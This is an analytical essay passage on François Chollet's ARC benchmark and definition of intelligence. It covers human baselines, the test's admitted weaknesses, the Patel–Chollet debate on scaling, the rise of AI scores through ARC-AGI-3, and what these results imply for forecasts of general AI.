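The 98.8% counts a task as solved if any of about ten people solved it within three attempts, so a machine that scores below it may still have beaten the average person by a wide margin. The figure shows that ordinary people, and not just Chollet's three high-IQ testers, can solve nearly all of the public puzzles. The averages are less certain, because LeGris and colleagues say they reflect what a paid internet worker will do at that pay rate and might change with different incentives.

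### The weaknesses Chollet admitted

Kilcher's chapter on ARC's weaknesses lasts 25 seconds. Chollet's list deserves longer, because researchers have since gathered evidence on much of it.

To make up for the missing figures on generalization difficulty, he planned to estimate each task's difficulty from the share of people who solve it, then test his formula by checking how strongly an approximation of it correlated with those estimates. LeGris and colleagues collected the human success rates. With ten people per task, though, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the ranking of individual tasks is rough.

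LeGris and colleagues also couldn't say why the evaluation tasks are harder. Larger grids don't explain it, since grid size had almost no correlation with success on that set. People who solved the tasks spent longer thinking about the evaluation ones, 97 seconds per attempt against 66 for the training ones. They suspect that the operations are harder to spot or the programs are longer. Length alone wouldn't count as difficulty under Chollet's definition, because good demonstrations can determine all of a long program. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) studies machines instead, using a taxonomy to break down the tasks' generalization difficulty and training experiments to measure how efficiently a system picks up skill.

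Chollet also had not shown that ARC is valid, meaning that scores predict anything outside the test. He wanted large studies of people, like the ones psychologists run for IQ tests. *H-ARC* doesn't test validity, because its participants only did ARC puzzles. It does compare people's mistakes with those of two language-model systems from 2024. The grid was the wrong size in more than a quarter of people's wrong answers and in about a tenth of the systems'. When the size was right, people's and the systems' wrong answers were about equally far from the correct grid, but they differed from each other. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and the systems make different kinds of errors. The evidence for this is modest, because they don't report how much people's wrong answers differ from one another, and people had to set the grid size by hand.

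A narrower doubt about validity is that a solver may get the right grid without learning the rule. Now that AI systems have nearly saturated the original puzzles, *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a solver can reuse the rule it inferred across closely related applications, rather than proposing harder puzzles. In the contact puzzle, for instance, someone who has learned the rule should have no trouble if the shape and the square are somewhere else. This seems like the right check, because one correct answer is weak evidence that a solver has acquired a skill.

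Chollet also worried that 1,000 tasks might be too few and too alike, which would leave room for shortcuts. He hoped that public contests would expose any shortcuts. Johnson and colleagues point out that one person designed all the tasks, sometimes with the help of simple programs. This makes the problem worse, because the designer's habits are likely to recur across tasks, and developers can study 800 of the tasks before facing the private set.

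The all-or-nothing scoring bothered him too. He suggested letting the solver ask for new test inputs and get feedback until it could answer reliably, then scoring it by how much feedback it needed. That would be much closer to Chollet's definition. All-or-nothing scoring may miss how much a solver improves with feedback. On the evaluation tasks, a second attempt raised people's success rate from 47.8% to 60.2%, although the only feedback was that the first answer was wrong.

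His last doubt is whether the priors in ARC match what people are born with. The studies of adults can't resolve this, because the participants in *H-ARC* were about 40 on average, and by that age people have seen plenty of diagrams and probably some video games. Their success shows that the puzzles suit what adults know, some of which they may have learned. Chollet didn't expect practice on the training set to improve people's scores, but he acknowledged that this would need to be tested.

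### Kilcher's comments

The series ends with a two-and-a-half-minute section, starting at 31:25, that Kilcher titled "My Comments & Ideas". His video description lists the title but doesn't include the ideas.

Kilcher had already discussed ARC in June 2020 in *Francois Chollet* (2020), a video Tim Scarfe made with him and Connor Shorten. One chapter, from 43:39 to 50:20, is titled "Yannic's take on ARC challenge". The next covers a potential algorithm for ARC based on meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. The chapter list doesn't show whether the algorithm was Kilcher's idea. Scarfe promised to release the entire conversation as a podcast. This is apparently Machine Learning Street Talk's *Francois Chollet* (2020), an episode dated 19 June that runs more than two and a half hours.

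## What the definition means for forecasts of general AI

If intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, rising scores on known tasks are weak evidence that AGI is near. Developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data and built-in knowledge, so a system can score highly without learning efficiently.

How much an exam pass should change a forecast depends on how much more often an efficient learner would pass than an inefficient one. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 20% chance of learning as efficiently as a person. An efficient learner would pass some well-known exam 90% of the time, and an inefficient learner trained heavily for it would pass 80% of the time. A pass should then raise the forecaster's estimate to only 22%. If nobody could have prepared for the exam, the inefficient learner might pass only 10% of the time, and a pass would raise the estimate to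 69%, assuming the efficient learner still passed 90% of the time.

This removes one reason to expect AGI soon, but only for people who mean the same thing by AGI as Chollet does. It doesn't show that AGI is far away.

### Whether work requires intelligence

Chollet defended the inference against Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024). Patel presented the argument of people who expect larger language models to lead to AGI. These models train on a huge share of what people have written. Patel asked why it matters that they struggle with things outside that text if it covers nearly everything a job requires.

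He imagined a company that records the screen of every remote worker, trains a model on the recordings and replaces all the workers with it, producing trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said this would still be memorization and could succeed if the work never changed, but he didn't count automation as intelligence.

This is a large concession, because someone who wants to know when AI will take over office work may not need to know how efficiently it learns.

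Chollet's answer was that the world does change. He compared life to a strategy game with a partly hidden map. A player who could see the whole map could memorize every route, but one who can't has to work out new routes while playing. Many insects get by on evolved instincts because their surroundings are predictable enough. A self-driving car trained around San Francisco would fail in London, where people drive on the left. He thought an employer would probably notice on the first day that a new programmer was a language model, and he predicted there would be more software engineers in five years.

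Patel repeatedly asked when in a programmer's day memorized methods would fail. Chollet said that novelty was everywhere and suggested sending the worker an ARC puzzle, but he never named a specific moment. This seems like the weakest part of his case, because the novelty in ordinary work may be mild enough that retraining every few months keeps up with it. An employer would only care about the price of retraining, even though it would be a very inefficient way to learn.

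### Whether scale brings generalization

Patel also argued that skill and learning efficiency rise together. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model could then translate it. Patel doubted that he could learn Spanish that way. On this view, a model becomes a good learner by training on more data.

Chollet assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its training data. His own example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, although the method is the same.

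Chollet agreed with part of Patel's argument. He said that bigger models learn new patterns from less data because they have more reusable pieces to build on, and that their limited storage pushes them toward general rules. Patel brought up "grokking", where a network memorizes its training examples and then, with more training, finds the rule behind them. Chollet accepted that this leads to generalization, but said it stops working when a task is too unlike anything in the training data, as he thought ARC puzzles were.

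So Patel and Chollet were closer than they sounded. Their remaining disagreement was about learning while working on a problem, which most language models in 2024 did not do. Patel said that people who bet on scale knew this and thought the ability would be fairly easy to add to a large model. Chollet replied that this ability was the important part and not at all easy to add.

### What Kilcher discussed

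Kilcher took part in two long podcast conversations related to this question in 2020. In the September episode, *UK Algoshambles, Neuralink, GPT-3 and Intelligence*, Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher (2020) responded to Chollet's interview with Lex Fridman. They spent about 17 minutes on GPT-3 and over an hour on intelligence. The episode begins with that summer's British exam scandal, and its description includes a complaint that schools coach students for exams without teaching them the subject. This closely resembles Chollet's complaint about benchmarks, though the description doesn't attribute it to any one of the three speakers.

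In November the same three talked to Connor Leahy, a founder of the research group EleutherAI. Machine Learning Street Talk labels 13 minutes of that episode "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". The label doesn't show how their views had changed, or whether all three had changed theirs. Neither episode's description attributes a view on AGI, or a predicted date for it, to Kilcher.

### Where the scores came from

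Since then, AI systems have gone from failing most ARC puzzles to solving nearly all of them, and ARC Prize has twice released a harder test.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Kaggle winner | about 21% |
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Jack Cole's language model | 35% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, public | OpenAI's o3 | 82.8% to 91.5% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Kaggle winner | 24.03% |
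| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Kaggle winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100% |

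The 2020 winner searched through combinations of grid operations that a programmer had written by hand. Cole used much more data, training a fairly small model on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles. His system then trained a little more on each test puzzle before answering it. Chollet told Patel that without this last step, such a model solved only 1% or 2% of the puzzles. Learning during the test was therefore essential, but it depended on the earlier training on millions of puzzles.

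Computation during the test played a large part in o3's scores. The lower score cost about $17 per puzzle. The higher score, nine percentage points above it, would have cost nearly $2,900 per puzzle if the price rose in proportion to the computation.

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in March 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of it for $2.20 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% for $0.81 per task on its own, and 54% for about $31 with software from the company Poetiq. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that the software has a model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, and fixes the errors. Both Gemini results used the same model, so the 23-point gain came from how Poetiq used it and from spending nearly 40 times as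 much per task.

Training data probably helped too. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model used ARC's colors to refer to the numbers in the grid, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colors. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, and concluded that private test puzzles no longer gave full protection if they were too similar to the public ones. In its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize judged that the best models still reasoned well only in areas their training had covered.

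Two much smaller systems are better evidence of efficient learning. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters. It starts from random settings, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. That is about the same percentage as the 2020 winner, but CompressARC had no library of grid operations. Under Chollet's formula, it would earn a good deal of credit for each puzzle and might outrank systems that solve many more.

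A year later, AI systems had beaten ARC-AGI-2 as well. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four contest teams passed 85% on the private tasks, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The systems had to run offline, so the teams couldn't use the largest commercial models during the test. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test.

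### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a list of legal actions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal by trial and error. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. This is much closer to Chollet's definition than earlier versions were, because actions are a rough measure of experience.

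In the first results, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. Even the tripled score was far below the human baseline. A system can evidently do original mathematics and still be bad at learning small games, which supports Patel's view that valuable work may not depend on humanlike learning efficiency.

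Zeng and colleagues then got about 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights. Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. When the first model did badly on a game, a second one played it and the researchers kept the better score, a kind of help that a human beginner doesn't get.

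GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin's headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is only half right. The second harness gives the model no information about the games, and people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The higher score is therefore arguably fairer to compare with human scores, though the lower one is better for comparing companies. The model had also improved a lot. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, compared with Astra's 62.7%.

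Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, which cost less because it needed fewer moves. Using more reasoning and less experience looks like better learning in Chollet's sense. But the score doesn't correct for priors, so we can't tell from it how much of this ability came from training on similar games.

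By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the open-source contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Its summer entry had been a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026).

### How Chollet's forecast changed

In 2024 Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, but o3 did so in about six months. He was right that models needed to do more than recall an answer. For forecasting when AGI will arrive, though, it matters more that the people betting on scale correctly expected developers to build models that could do this soon.

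He had also told Patel that AGI would "quite possibly" be on track if a language model reached 80% without training aimed at the test. By that December he was saying instead that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize repeated this standard a year later and said it had not yet been met. It also said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations were still science fiction.

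After Astra, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine, which doesn't give a year.

The newer standard fits Chollet's original argument, since he never thought that passing one fixed test would prove intelligence. But it makes forecasting difficult, because testers might run out of ideas for tests before the gap between people and machines has closed, and nobody can predict when that will happen. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas. If ordinary people also find that hard, the test will no longer measure the gap he described.

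### One result, several dates

After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. Neither defined it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. ARC Prize itself cautions that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI. Marcus agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and thinks the key question is how robustly Astra can model unfamiliar situations.

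A forecast of general AI depends partly on what people mean by the term. ARC Prize wants humanlike learning efficiency. In *ARC-AGI Series*, it says the popular definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, is a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. OpenAI's definition is also economic, and Astra's ARC scores don't settle whether Astra meets it, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

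The question of when AI will outperform nine out of ten professionals in every office job is about skill. Forecasters could answer it without any view on how efficiently the AI learns.

Astra's result might bring their dates forward, since a system that learns quickly needs less training for each occupation. But this milestone and Chollet's could arrive in either order. A company could train a slow learner in each occupation until it beat the professionals in all of them, and Chollet would still not call it intelligent. Or a system could learn anything as efficiently as an average person and fall far short of the office milestone, because an average person isn't in the top tenth of every profession. Someone could expect Chollet's kind of AGI within a few years and still put the office milestone decades away.
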